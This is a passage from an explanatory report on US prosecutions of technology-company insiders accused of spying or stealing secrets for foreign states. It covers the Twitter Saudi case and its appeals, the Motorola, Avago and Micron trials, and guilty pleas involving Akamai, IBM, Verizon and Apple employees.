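As at Google, the key tip came from outside the company. Late in 2015 Western intelligence officials warned Twitter that Saudi operatives were grooming Alzabarah, according to a New York Times report published three years later. Twitter questioned him that December about his repeated visits to the @mujtahidd account and suspended him. According to the complaint, he asked Almutairi and others for help in leaving the country. He flew out with his family the next day, resigned by email on the way, and later went to work for MiSK.

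The same month, Twitter warned a small group of users that state-backed actors might have targeted their accounts. It did not tell them that the suspect was an employee, or which state was involved. The FBI investigated without any public announcement.

The New York Times made the case public on 20 October 2018. The FBI had learned that the article was coming and flew two agents from the San Francisco area to Seattle the night before. They found Abouammo in his driveway, and he immediately asked whether they had come about the article. He said he felt bad about introducing Alzabarah to Saudi officials.

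Over several hours he told them that Binasaker had pressed him to look at @mujtahidd and that he had done so, but he denied passing on any private information. He described the watch as "plasticky and cheap", worth about $500. He said the money was for consulting after he left Twitter and that he had an invoice to prove it. He then went upstairs and emailed the agents an invoice for $100,000. The file's metadata showed that he had created it while they waited downstairs.

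FBI agents arrested Abouammo on 5 November 2019, and prosecutors unsealed the complaint the next day. *Ex-Twitter Employees Charged in Saudi Government Spy Plot* (Burnson, 2019) reported that Twitter applauded the Justice Department's action. The newspaper report had come almost four years after Abouammo first looked at the account, and the charges came almost five years after. The newspaper report also determined when the FBI first questioned him, and that interview gave prosecutors the false invoice and his description of Binasaker's standing in Saudi Arabia.

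### Eleven counts

The first indictment, in November 2019, charged Abouammo only with acting as a foreign government's agent and falsifying a record. Alzabarah and Almutairi were also charged as agents, but both were believed to be in Saudi Arabia, and neither has answered the charge in court. After plea talks with Abouammo failed, prosecutors added fraud and money-laundering charges in 2020.

Several of these counts were for honest services fraud, which here meant taking bribes to betray an employer. The trial lasted two weeks, and the jury returned its verdict on 9 August 2022.

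| Count | Charge | Verdict | After the appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Acting as an agent of a foreign government | Guilty | Stands |
| 2 | Conspiracy to commit wire fraud and honest services fraud | Guilty | Stands |
| 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | Wire fraud and honest services fraud, including counts based on acts by Alzabarah and Almutairi | Not guilty | Final |
| 5 | Wire fraud and honest services fraud, over a message between Abouammo and Binasaker on 9 July 2015 | Guilty | Stands |
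| 9, 10 | International money laundering, over transfers from the Lebanese account | Guilty | Stands |
| 11 | Falsifying a record to obstruct a federal investigation | Guilty | Overturned in June 2026 |

The acquittals covered a conversation between Alzabarah and Almutairi in May 2015, two of Alzabarah's lookups in July and his call with Binasaker in September. Most of this happened after Abouammo had left the company. Abouammo's lawyers argued that acquitting him on these counts was inconsistent with convicting him of conspiring with the same two men. Chen disagreed, because jurors could have found that there was a conspiracy and still thought these acts fell outside Abouammo's part in it. Whatever its reasoning, the jury was more willing to hold Abouammo responsible for his own dealings with Binasaker than for what Alzabarah did later.

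At trial his lawyer, Angela Chuang, conceded that he had broken Twitter's rules by not telling the company about the watch and $100,000 in cash. She called the gifts "pocket change" in a Saudi culture of lavish generosity, according to The Vibes' *Ex-Twitter worker gets prison time in Saudi spy case*.

The defence also called a witness named Neboisa, who had received a watch and money from Binasaker and MiSK and had told the FBI that such gifts were customary. She retracted part of that account on the stand. Custom could explain the watch Abouammo received, but it did much less to explain a payment into an account in his father's name in the same month as the lookups.

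Two weeks after the verdict, The Washington Post reported a whistleblower complaint by Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief. He alleged that the company left insider threats "virtually unmonitored" and that about half of its 10,000 employees could reach live systems and user data. The defence asked for a new trial, partly because the complaint cast doubt on testimony about Twitter's access logs. Judge Chen refused, noting that its lawyers had already questioned Twitter's witnesses on those points.

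### Proof of foreign direction

On the agent count, the two sides disagreed mainly about whom Abouammo had been working for. The defence said that Binasaker, who ran a charity that UNESCO lists as non-governmental, held no public office and was merely close to someone powerful. It argued that if "proximity to power" were enough, nobody could tell how close a person had to be for the law to apply.

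Prosecutors answered with an expert on Saudi politics, Kristin Diwan, who testified that power in the kingdom comes from closeness to the ruler and that MiSK worked to advance the prince's agenda. They also had Binasaker's May 2015 application for a visa reserved for diplomats and official travellers, which listed him as a "foreign official/employee" and the royal court as his employer.

The defence objected that the visa came too late to reveal his status during the lookups, which had ended in February. Abouammo's own statements undermined much of that objection. While at Twitter he had told colleagues that he was working with the king's team, and in 2018 he blamed his departure partly on "mounting pressure" from contacts in the Saudi government.

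Chen instructed the jury using a Justice Department regulation that defines a foreign government to include people who exercise real political authority and bodies to which they delegate it. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit held more simply that Binasaker's exact title did not matter because "he was acting for the Kingdom, and Abouammo knew this" (December 2024 opinion, reprinted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Appendix*, 2025).

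Abouammo's case was a poor one for raising the defence's concern that "official" was vague. But the court left the word's meaning open, so the concern could still arise in a future case involving a courtier with looser ties to the state and no visa form.

The evidence that Abouammo passed on what he saw was weaker, and Chen acknowledged that none of it was direct. Abouammo and Binasaker talked over WhatsApp, which encrypts messages, and investigators never recovered the content. Jurors had to infer that he shared the information from the order of events: Binasaker mentioned the accounts, Abouammo accessed them, the two men were in frequent contact and the money followed.

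That is only an inference, though a reasonable one. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Abouammo v. United States* (2026) states as fact that he provided confidential information about two dissidents, but the justices were deciding only where one count could be tried and did not review this point.

### Why the agent charge fits user data

Prosecutors would have struggled to charge Abouammo under either trade-secret law. A company might argue that its whole user database is a trade secret, but a rival social network would gain almost nothing from a critic's phone number, even though it matters to the government hunting for him. The trade-secret laws also protect the owner of the information, not the user, who suffers most of the harm.

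The foreign-agent law does not require a trade secret. It grew out of the Espionage Act of 1917, and the Ninth Circuit quoted other appeals courts that call it a "catch-all" for conduct on a foreign government's behalf. That conduct can be as minor as opening a profile page. Because the crime is acting on the agreement, the missing WhatsApp messages mattered less. Prosecutors have not used the law in the OpenAI case, which also involves Saudi contacts.

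Chen found that the federal sentencing guidelines had no provision for convictions under this law. The guidelines range in Abouammo's case came from the fraud, money laundering and obstruction counts, and it depended on the dollar value assigned to data that has no obvious price.

### Sentence and appeals

The sentencing range was 70 to 87 months. Prosecutors asked for a little over seven years. The defence asked for probation at home, citing Abouammo's health, his clean record and family troubles during his time at Twitter, according to Dawn's *Ex-Twitter worker gets 3.5-year US prison term for spying for Saudi Arabia*.

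In December 2022 Chen sentenced him to 42 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $242,000, the value of the watch and two of the wire transfers. In the U.S. Justice Department's *Former Twitter Employee Sentenced to 42 Months in Federal Prison*, the local US attorney said the court had described the co-defendant who fled as "even more culpable".

In *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* (December 2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld every conviction but threw out the sentence. Chen had treated the $242,000 as Twitter's loss, reasoning that what Saudi Arabia was willing to pay indicated what the data was worth. The appeals judges found too little connection between the bribes and any loss to the company, and gave prosecutors another chance to prove one.

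Chen had said that the agent count alone justified 42 months, but the judges sent that sentence back too because it appeared to match the flawed ones. Chen set a new hearing for 26 June 2025. Abouammo left prison that month, according to The Straits Times' *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*. Whether Chen imposed a new sentence is unconfirmed.

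Abouammo also argued that the fraud and laundering charges came too late. The five-year time limit, extended by agreement, expired on 7 April 2020, when the pandemic had shut down the grand jury. Prosecutors filed the charges themselves that day, without the indictment they would need for a trial, which they obtained in July. The Ninth Circuit rejected his argument because federal law allows a new indictment within six months after such a filing is dismissed.

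In December 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear only Ahmad Abouammo's challenge to where he was tried. He had made the false invoice in Seattle, but prosecutors tried him in San Francisco, where the FBI agents were based. The Ninth Circuit had allowed this because he meant the invoice to obstruct a San Francisco investigation.

On 11 June 2026 the justices unanimously disagreed. The Constitution entitles defendants to a trial where the crime took place, and Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that this crime consists only of falsifying a document with the intent to obstruct. Abouammo would have committed it even if he had never sent the invoice, so only a court in Washington state, where he falsified it, could try him for it. Prosecutors may be able to bring the count again there, since a trial in the wrong place does not usually rule out another. The ruling did not affect the other five convictions.

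### What the dissidents said

At the sentencing hearing, Chen heard from the sister of a Red Cross worker in Saudi Arabia who had posted satire about the government on Twitter. She testified that the authorities had detained her brother because of his account, held him in solitary confinement and tortured him with beatings and electric shocks. He went to hospital with life-threatening injuries and has since disappeared. The appeal judges recounted her testimony but did not link his account to either of the two that Abouammo viewed.

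Omar Abdulaziz, another Saudi dissident, sued Twitter in 2019. He alleged that the company had negligently failed to stop Saudi agents on its staff from opening his account, and that the kingdom then used the information to harass him. Law360's *9th Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Saudi Dissident’s Suit Over Twitter Info Theft* (2024) reports that he said the theft by two employees endangered him and his family.

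No court decided whether Twitter had been negligent. A trial judge dismissed the suit, and in November 2024 a divided Ninth Circuit panel agreed that the plaintiff had sued too late. California allows two years for such claims, and the majority held that he had "reason to discover" his claim by 2016, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024). Under that ruling, his deadline passed no later than 2018, the year the public first read about Alzabarah.

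## Motorola, Avago and Micron: three trials over a state's role

Prosecutors convicted Abouammo without having to show that he took a trade secret. In three other cases, all involving technology that they said was bound for China, they had to prove both a theft and that the defendant intended it to benefit a government or state-controlled body. The defendants were Hanjuan Jin, an engineer at Motorola; Hao Zhang, an engineer at the chip company Skyworks; and Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned maker of memory chips. All three waived a jury trial, so a judge alone decided each case.

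### Hanjuan Jin's three days back at work

Jin, an American citizen who had studied physics in China, joined Motorola near Chicago as a software engineer in 1998. She worked on iDEN, a mobile phone system that only Motorola made. Its best-known feature was push-to-talk, which lets a phone work like a walkie-talkie. Her reviews were good, and she received eight merit raises.

Judge Ruben Castillo's 2012 ruling after the trial, *United States v. Hanjuan Jin*, gives the fullest account of what she did. From 2004 Jin also worked for another telecommunications company, Lemko, against Motorola's rules. Lemko took her to Beijing twice in 2005 to test equipment with Sun Kaisens, a Chinese company that also develops communications systems for the Chinese military. In early 2006 she fell seriously ill with meningitis and went on medical leave. By the summer she was emailing a Sun Kaisens manager about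 a job. When she visited Beijing that winter, another manager gave her project documents and asked how much she could help. She regarded this as a probationary period. Several of the Chinese documents agents later found on her drives had the Chinese military's "secret" marking.

Jin flew back to Chicago on 15 February 2007. A week later she reserved two one-way tickets to China, one for the following Monday and one for that Wednesday. On the Friday before those flights, she told Motorola that she was fit to work, but a company nurse could not reach Jin's manager to approve her return. Jin believed that her badge would not open the doors over the weekend, so she gave up the Monday flight and bought the Wednesday ticket.

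On Monday her manager asked her to read up on a project. She copied thousands of files instead, few of which were related to it. She left after midnight with two shopping bags, returned, and walked out again with an armful of papers while a security guard held the door. Around noon on Tuesday she emailed her manager that one day's work had exhausted her and she would volunteer to be laid off. That night she went back and copied 1,868 more documents.

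A customs officer making random checks stopped Jin on Wednesday as she boarded. She first said she was carrying $10,000, then $11,000. The officer found $31,252 in her bags, along with Motorola papers marked confidential, a hard drive and the Chinese documents. FBI agents questioned her for four or five hours and let her go home. The next day she tried to leave on a flight that customs officials had arranged for her, and officers stopped her again.

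Motorola played no part in catching Jin. It kept records of who opened which file but had no alert for heavy downloading because it would have produced too many false alarms. Prosecutors filed a complaint in March 2008, a year after the airport search. Jin told the agents that she had no connections with the Chinese government. She said she wanted the papers to refresh her memory after a long illness and to help her get her next job, and that she never intended to harm Motorola.

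### Why the judge split the verdict

Prosecutors built the case on three documents and charged Jin with theft and economic espionage over each. One described how to extend push-to-talk from one city to another, and another listed the messages that pass between two parts of the network. The third covered a method of locating emergency callers, and Motorola had largely abandoned that method.

The defence expert, Ray Nettleton, testified that iDEN was a technological dead end and that he could not imagine why anyone would have built such a system in 2007, when better standards were free to use. Castillo accepted that iDEN was old, but it was still gaining customers in some countries, and he found that each document contained a table or figure that a rival would need to build compatible equipment. He also held that Motorola's guards, passwords and confidentiality agreements were reasonable protection,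 despite the guard at the door. Jin had taken the files to prepare for a job at Sun Kaisens, and that was enough economic benefit to count as theft.

On the economic espionage charges, prosecutors argued that Sun Kaisens worked for the Chinese military, that Jin knew this, and that the stolen documents concerned telecommunications. Castillo did not dispute those facts, but he held that they did not prove she intended to benefit China or knew that the theft would do so. Nobody had asked her to take the files, and there was no evidence that she planned to give them to Sun Kaisens or the Chinese government.

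The Chinese documents in her luggage, which prosecutors had used to tie Sun Kaisens to the military, also weakened the prosecution's case. They described networks with fast data links, resistance to jamming and direct radio contact between handsets, none of which iDEN could provide. Prosecutors pointed to three brief mentions of radio channel widths that might have suited iDEN, but Castillo answered that Tetra, a better, public standard, would have fitted those channels too. A slide about Israel's secure phones also did not help, as it did not mention iDEN. He called the connection "a stretch at best".

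The lack of any request or plan is a stronger reason for the acquittal than the age of the technology, because a person could commit the crime by taking outdated files in the mistaken belief that they would help an army. Castillo reasoned the same way on the theft counts, convicting Jin because she thought the files would help her in her new job, although Sun Kaisens probably had little use for them. She had told the agents about that job, but no comparable evidence showed what she thought the Chinese military would gain.

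Castillo's findings also suggest a benefit unrelated to building a network. He noted that the secrets could help someone intercept calls or messages on iDEN, and that the Israeli military was a customer. An intelligence service might want that ability whatever equipment its own army used. He did not return to the point when he ruled on espionage, and there was no sign that Jin had thought of it.

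Castillo sentenced Jin to 48 months in prison. At sentencing, a judge can rely on facts that are more likely than not to be true, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Hanjuan Jin*, records that Castillo increased her sentencing range on this basis. The evidence of a foreign benefit therefore counted against her at sentencing even though it had been too weak to convict her. Writing for the appeals court in *United States v. Jin*, Posner (2013) upheld the conviction and the sentence, which he called lenient because she had repeatedly lied to federal agents.

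### From Avago to Tianjin

Hao Zhang and Wei Pang, both Chinese citizens, met as doctoral students at the University of Southern California, where the Pentagon's research agency funded their work. In 2006 Zhang joined Skyworks in Massachusetts and Pang joined Avago in Colorado. Both worked on FBARs, radio filters containing a thin film that vibrates at a chosen frequency, which lets a phone pick out one signal and block the rest. Prosecutors said Avago had spent about 20 years and $50 million on the technology.

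The most detailed history of the scheme is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* of April 2015, which charged Zhang, Pang and four others. It is the prosecution's version, and only Zhang has stood trial. The indictment quotes a former classmate's October 2006 notes, headed "Cost saving by moving Avago to China". The group first looked for private money, as Linwei Ding later did. In June 2007 a venture capitalist raised concerns about who owned the technology and about the founders' jobs at companies that made the same product.

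They had more success with Tianjin University. Pang lectured there in January 2008. In July a vice-president of the university wrote to ask about possible disputes over his employer's patents and trade secrets. University officials flew to California at the end of August, met the group at a house in San Jose, and a week later promised funding, equipment and space. Prosecutors alleged that three days later Pang emailed Zhang a file of Avago's secrets.

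In February 2009 Zhang proposed to a university official that he stay at Skyworks until he could "master the technology" the company had just assigned him to. He and Pang left in June and became professors in Tianjin. The university allegedly directed them to set up a Cayman Islands shell company, Novana, to make the technology appear to have a legitimate origin. In 2011 the university's investment company and the group formed a joint venture, ROFS Microsystems, to manufacture the filters.

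Avago found out through the men's patent applications. Zhang applied for US patents in his name alone, and prosecutors alleged that he left Pang off so that Avago would not recognise its former employee. Avago noticed the applications in the autumn of 2011. Pang's old boss, Rich Ruby, visited the Tianjin laboratory while in China for a conference and recognised Avago's technology there. He confronted Pang, who denied having any company.

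The public heard nothing for another three and a half years. The indictment stayed sealed until agents arrested Zhang when he landed in Los Angeles on 16 May 2015, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Professors Among Six Defendants Charged with Economic Espionage*. The case thus became public about eight and a half years after the planning notes. A university official said the university had seen no evidence that the professors were spies. The other defendants were in China, so Zhang was probably the only one who would face trial, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese professor in US convicted of stealing tech secrets, economic espionage*.

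### How a university became a foreign instrumentality

Prosecutors named the Chinese government as a beneficiary, along with four bodies they called foreign instrumentalities: the university, its investment company, ROFS and the state-sponsored development zone in Tianjin where the venture was based. The university fit the legal definition most easily. According to the indictment, it was a state university and part of the Ministry of Education. It also took part in a ministry programme to build world-class universities, which the ministry had said should strengthen the national economy.

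The investment company qualified through the university, its sole owner. ROFS was a less clear case because private founders owned part of it, but prosecutors needed only one of these bodies to qualify.

The definition makes no exception for teaching and research, which gave the defence its best argument. Zhang's lawyers said he was advancing scientific knowledge, not working for the benefit of the Chinese state. They conceded much of the evidence, including emails that allegedly contained trade secrets and his admissions to the FBI, and spent their closing argument on the espionage charges. Legal experts told the South China Morning Post that choosing a judge over a jury was a form of "damage control". In 2015, Zhang told the Chinese newspaper Global Times that researchers were entitled to profit from their own results, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Silicon Valley Spy Case Links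 ZTE, PLA to Stolen US Technology*.

Judge Edward Davila convicted Zhang on all 26 counts on 26 June 2020, after a four-day trial. Davila cited evidence that the university had sponsored the plan. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Citizen Sentenced For Economic Espionage, Theft Of Trade Secrets, And Conspiracy*, he found that Zhang "knew that the business would benefit instrumentalities" of China, including the university. Once Zhang knew that a state body would gain, his motives did not matter, even if he only wanted a laboratory and a share in a company.

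The dates of the charges also helped the prosecution. The individual espionage counts begin in March 2010 and concern patent applications and emails, not the copying of files at Avago and Skyworks in 2008 and 2009, probably because of the usual five-year time limit for bringing charges. Zhang had worked for Tianjin University for nine months by March 2010, so he knew about the state body at the time of each act. Ding's uploads, by contrast, came before his first known contact with a state body, and the judge did not accept his later download as a new theft. A patent application is harder to dismiss as a continuation of an earlier theft, because filing one discloses the secret to a patent office that will normally publish it.

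Prosecutors also had evidence of military interest. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, reported a 2015 message in which Zhang said that "Institute 13", part of a state-owned electronics group, was the venture's only client for military products. That message would have been weak proof of his intentions five years earlier. The reported reasons for the verdict concern the university's sponsorship, for which the evidence was older and more direct.

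Davila sentenced Zhang to 18 months in prison, ordered him to pay $476,835 in restitution and took away the US patents he had obtained with Avago's technology. Jin, whom Castillo had acquitted of espionage, received a sentence more than twice as long.

### Fujian Jinhua's acquittal

Micron, an American company, makes DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. US prosecutors alleged that engineers left its Taiwanese subsidiary for United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese chipmaker, and took Micron's designs with them. UMC was developing DRAM for Fujian Jinhua, a company the Chinese state had set up to make memory chips in China. In 2018 prosecutors charged UMC, Fujian Jinhua and three former Micron employees as part of the China Initiative.

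UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to a single charge of trade-secret theft, agreed to pay a $60 million fine and promised to help the prosecution. In return, prosecutors dropped the economic espionage charge, so UMC did not have to admit that it had intended to benefit a state.

Fujian Jinhua pleaded not guilty. Judge Maxine Chesney acquitted it of both the alleged theft and the espionage in February 2024, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage* (2024). Prosecutors did not have to infer a link to the state, because the state owned the company, but they still had to prove that Fujian Jinhua itself had knowingly taken part in stealing Micron's secrets. Chesney held that they had not proved this. UMC's plea could establish what UMC's staff had done, but it was poor evidence of what its mainland Chinese customer knew about the source of the designs.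 Exactly where Chesney thought the proof fell short remains unconfirmed.

The companies had also been suing each other in the United States and China since the winter of 2017–18. UMC paid Micron an undisclosed sum to settle in 2021. In December 2023, two months before the verdict, Micron and Fujian Jinhua agreed on confidential terms to drop all their claims against each other. As a result, no US civil jury decided whether Fujian Jinhua had used Micron's designs.

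### What the judges accepted as proof

| Evidence of a state's role | Case | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A state university sponsored the venture, and the defendant dealt with its officials before the charged acts | Zhang | Convicted of economic espionage |
| The defendant's next employer developed equipment for the Chinese military | Jin | Acquitted of economic espionage |
| The defendant sought state customers and grants after the theft | Ding | Espionage verdicts overturned |
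| The accused company belonged to the state | Fujian Jinhua | Acquitted of theft and espionage |

Ownership records and ministry lists can usually settle whether a body belongs to a state. The verdicts depended much more on what the accused knew or did. Davila accepted as evidence that the defendant had dealt directly with a state body about the same technology while the defendant could still have refused to go on. Castillo would not infer a benefit to the Chinese military merely because Jin's prospective employer supplied it, and Chhabria would not infer from Ding's later sales plans what he had intended when he made the earlier uploads. Chesney's verdict shows that state ownership cannot make up for missing proof of the theft.

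These are the decisions of individual trial judges, and no other court has to follow them. But Castillo and Davila read the law similarly. Both asked whether the defendant knew that a state would gain, and Davila had much better evidence on that question. Castillo would probably have convicted Jin of espionage if he had seen even one email in which a Sun Kaisens manager asked for Motorola's files on the army's behalf. Zhang, while still employed at Skyworks, had written to a university official about how long he should stay at the company to learn its technology.

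## Guilty pleas at Akamai, IBM, Verizon and Apple

Hanjuan Jin and Hao Zhang went to trial, so a judge had to decide what the evidence of a state's role proved. When a defendant pleads guilty, the admission settles that question. Three defendants admitted that they had worked for a foreign state or meant to benefit one: Elliot Doxer, who worked in finance at the internet company Akamai; Jiaqiang Xu, a software developer at IBM; and Ping Li, an engineer at Verizon. Xiaolang Zhang, a hardware engineer at Apple, admitted only to stealing a trade secret. Prosecutors have charged two other engineers on the same Apple project with similar thefts.

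### What a plea settles

Before entering judgment on a guilty plea, a federal judge must find a "factual basis" for it, meaning enough facts to support each element of the crime. This requirement is much easier to meet than the standard of proof at trial. The two sides usually agree on the facts, no defence lawyer cross-examines the investigators, and contrary evidence may never become public.

An admission is still strong evidence, because the defendant makes it under oath, with a lawyer's advice, and may go to prison for it. It is weaker on points the defendant has little reason to contest. Someone who clearly took the files may accept the prosecutors' account of whom he took them for if he expects a shorter sentence in return. A plea therefore can't show whether the link to a state would have withstood the kind of challenge Linwei Ding's lawyers made.

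| Defendant | Charges before the plea | Charge admitted | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doxer (Akamai) | Wire fraud | Economic espionage, one count | 6 months in prison, then 6 months of home confinement |
| Xu (IBM) | Economic espionage and theft of a trade secret, six counts | All six counts | 5 years |
| Li (Verizon) | Acting as an agent of a foreign government, and conspiring to do so | Conspiracy only | 4 years |
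| Zhang (Apple) | Theft of trade secrets, one count | The same count | 120 days |

Only Li's plea clearly reduced the charge. The complaint charged Doxer with wire fraud, and he pleaded guilty to economic espionage, which sounds worse but has a shorter maximum sentence (15 years, against 20 for wire fraud).

### Doxer's offer to the Israeli consulate

Akamai keeps copies of its customers' web pages and videos on servers around the world so that they load quickly. Doxer could see its customer contracts and invoices. On 22 June 2006 he emailed the Israeli consulate in Boston, offering any information that might help Israel. He later wrote that his main wish was "to help our homeland and our war against our enemies", according to the US Department of Justice's *Brookline Man Pleads Guilty to Foreign Economic Espionage* (2011). He also asked to be paid for the risk. Help Net Security's *Akamai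 insider pleads guilty to foreign economic espionage* reports that he wanted $3,000 and information about his estranged wife and son, who lived abroad.

Softpedia (2011) reported that the consulate alerted the American authorities and agreed to help them. In September 2007, about 15 months after the email, an FBI agent posing as an Israeli intelligence officer contacted Doxer. They set up a "dead drop", a hiding place where two people can exchange messages without meeting. Doxer went there at least 62 times between October 2007 and March 2009, sometimes only to check for new messages.

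He left a long list of Akamai's customers, contracts showing prices and end dates, and a staff directory with full contact details. He also described the company's physical and computer security in broad terms, and said he could travel to Israel and support "special and sensitive operations" around Boston. According to UPI (2011), prosecutors said the contracts he tried to sell included Akamai's agreements with the FBI.

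The public learned of the case when agents arrested Doxer on 6 October 2010, more than four years after his email. He pleaded guilty in August 2011 in the country's eighth prosecution for economic espionage. His lawyer told the Associated Press (2011) that he accepted responsibility. Judge Denise Casper sentenced him to six months in prison and a $25,000 fine (Boston Magazine, *Wannabe Spy Jailed for Economic Espionage*, 2011). Prosecutors had asked for 36 months.

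No Akamai secret reached Israel, and prosecutors did not accuse Israel of wrongdoing. Akamai found no evidence that Doxer had sold information to anyone else, according to Computerworld. Intent to help Israel was enough for the charge. Because Doxer thought his undercover contact was an Israeli officer, every delivery was evidence of that intent, which made it unusually easy to prove.

People caught in sting operations can claim entrapment as a defence if government agents induced them to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. Doxer would have struggled to use it, since he had made his offer more than a year before the FBI spoke to him. His case is strong evidence of his intentions, but it gives no indication of whether Israel was recruiting people at American technology companies.

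### Xu's file system and the false investors

Xu worked for IBM in China from November 2010 to May 2014. He had access to the source code of a clustered file system, software that lets many servers share the same store of data. Prosecutors never named the company in court documents, and reporters identified it from Xu's LinkedIn profile, according to CIO. IBM kept the code behind a firewall, and employees needed a particular official's approval to see it.

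After Xu resigned, two undercover officers contacted him. One posed as an investor who wanted to start a data storage company, and the other as that investor's project manager. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National Sentenced for Economic Espionage and Theft of a Trade Secret* describes how they built the case over the following year:

- In March 2015 Xu sent the officers some code as a sample of his work, and an IBM employee confirmed that it included IBM's proprietary material.
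- Xu offered to install the software remotely if the project manager connected a few computers into a small network. The FBI built the network to his specifications, and he uploaded the software in August.
- In September another IBM employee examined the upload. It appeared to be a working copy that someone outside the company had built from the source code.
- On 7 December Xu met the officers at a hotel in White Plains, New York. He showed them what he said was the source code on his laptop, and said that he could write scripts to hide where it came from.

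Agents arrested him at the hotel. Meeting him in New York also helped the FBI because US courts usually cannot reach someone who stays in China. The department did not explain in its announcement how the FBI first came to suspect Xu.

Unlike Doxer, Xu said that he had already supplied the stolen product to real customers, and he named several of them at the hotel. His account would have made entrapment hard to argue, and it meant that IBM had been harmed. According to Westfair Online, prosecutors asked for a sentence of up to 11 years and four months, and the defence asked for the time he had already served, a little over two years. Judge Kenneth Karas sentenced him to five years in January 2018.

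Xu intended to benefit China's National Health and Family Planning Commission, the ministry then responsible for hospitals and birth policy. An organisation that stores a lot of medical data could plausibly use such software. But the undercover officers had posed as private businesspeople, so his dealings with them proved theft for profit without proving anything about the Chinese state. The department's account of the operation does not include what he planned to give the commission, or when.

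Xu pleaded guilty to all six counts in May 2017, so prosecutors did not have to show that he was thinking of the commission when he took or copied the code. Ding's espionage verdicts were overturned on a similar question of timing. Xu's admission is good evidence that he meant to benefit the commission, but outsiders have little other evidence of how important it was to his plans.

### Li's ten years of requests

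Ping Li, an American citizen born in China, worked as a software engineer at Verizon for more than 26 years and joined the Indian IT company Infosys in 2018, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-Verizon, Infosys Employee Researched U.S. Cyberattacks for China*. He pleaded guilty to conspiring to act as an agent of China. Unlike Doxer and Xu, he was dealing with real intelligence officers.

Li admitted that from at least 2012 he had worked at the direction of officers of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. One officer was a former classmate, whom he visited in China several times, according to Gizmodo's *Florida Man Who Spied on Verizon for China Gets 4 Years*. Li also used anonymous online accounts to communicate with the ministry.

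The US Department of Justice's *Florida Telecommunications and Information Technology Worker Sentenced* lists some of the requests Li received. In August 2012 an officer asked about democracy advocates in the United States and practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China has banned. Within a week Li sent the name and biography of a person in St. Petersburg, Florida. In March 2015 an officer asked about branch offices Li's employer had opened in China, and he answered in three weeks. Two years later he uploaded a training plan to a shared account and asked the officer to delete it after reading.

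In May 2021 the ministry asked Li for information about hacking attacks on American companies, including a well-known attack that the Justice Department attributes to the Chinese government, and he replied within four days. In March 2022 he sent cybersecurity training materials and details of his new employer on the day an officer asked for them. That June an officer gave him the name and suspected address of someone who had fled China, and Li reported the same day on who owned the house.

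Little of this information looks like a trade secret, and some of it, such as who owns a house, is often public. But the foreign-agent law does not require the information to be secret. As in the Twitter case, the dissidents were probably in the most danger. The evidence against Li was stronger than the evidence against Ahmad Abouammo because the FBI had Li's emails. Li first claimed that his friend had only wanted stock market advice. When agents showed him the emails, he admitted doing research for China and sending internal training materials that he knew he was not allowed to share.

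In July 2024, prosecutors unsealed an indictment that charged Li with two counts carrying a combined maximum of 15 years in prison (US Department of Justice, *Florida Telecommunications and Information Technology Worker Charged with Acting as Agent*). A month later he pleaded guilty to only the conspiracy count, which reduced the maximum to five years (US Department of Justice, *Florida Telecommunications and Information Technology Worker Pleads Guilty*). In November the judge sentenced him to four years and fined him $250,000.

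Prosecutors dropped the count of acting as China's agent, which limited Li's punishment, but the facts he admitted still describe him acting as one, not just agreeing to do so. None of the department's three announcements explains how the FBI found him. Almost 12 years passed between the first request the announcements describe and the first public account.

### Three engineers on Apple's car project

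For years Apple tried to build a self-driving car, an effort known as Project Titan. Only about 5,000 of its more than 135,000 employees had permission to receive information about the project, and about 2,700 could open one or more of its databases, according to FBI agent Proudfoot's *Criminal Complaint* (2018). Prosecutors have accused three of the project's engineers of stealing its secrets.

Xiaolang Zhang designed and tested circuit boards that processed data from the car's sensors. On 30 April 2018, just back from paternity leave and a trip to China, he told his supervisor he was resigning to be near his sick mother. He then said he would be working for XMotors (now Xpeng), a Chinese maker of electric cars. The supervisor found him evasive and brought in a member of Apple's security staff, who cut off his access.

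Apple's logs recorded 3,390 entries of activity by Zhang in one database on 28 and 29 April, more than twice as many as in the nine months to March. Security cameras filmed him leaving the project's laboratories that Saturday night with a large box. Apple questioned him on 2 May. He first denied being on campus during his leave, then admitted copying files to his wife's laptop and taking a server and two circuit boards, which he returned. He said he wanted to study the data and that the hardware might help him in a new job within Apple.

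FBI agents searched Zhang's home in June and arrested him on 7 July at San Jose airport, where he had a last-minute ticket to China. It was a return ticket, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Indicted On Theft Of Trade Secrets* (2018), so the common description of him as fleeing is a little less certain. The charge covered a single file, a 25-page set of circuit board drawings. Xpeng said he had signed an intellectual property agreement on his first day and had never reported any problem, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese Employer Cooperating in FBI Investigation of Ex-Apple Worker* (2018). In 2022 the company denied any connection with the case, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported.

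Zhang pleaded not guilty, then changed his plea to guilty in August 2022. Judge Edward Davila ordered the plea agreement to stay under seal, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2022). Two years earlier, Davila had convicted Hao Zhang of economic espionage in a separate case. Law360 (2024) reported that prosecutors later asked for a year in prison to deter other Silicon Valley employees. In February 2024, Davila sentenced Zhang to 120 days and ordered him to pay $146,984 in restitution.

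Davila reduced Zhang's sentence under section 5K1.1 of the sentencing guidelines at the government's request, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Criminal Minutes* (2024). Prosecutors can make that request only for a defendant who has given substantial help in investigating or prosecuting someone else, so the sealed agreement may cover such cooperation. It is still unconfirmed whom Zhang helped them pursue.

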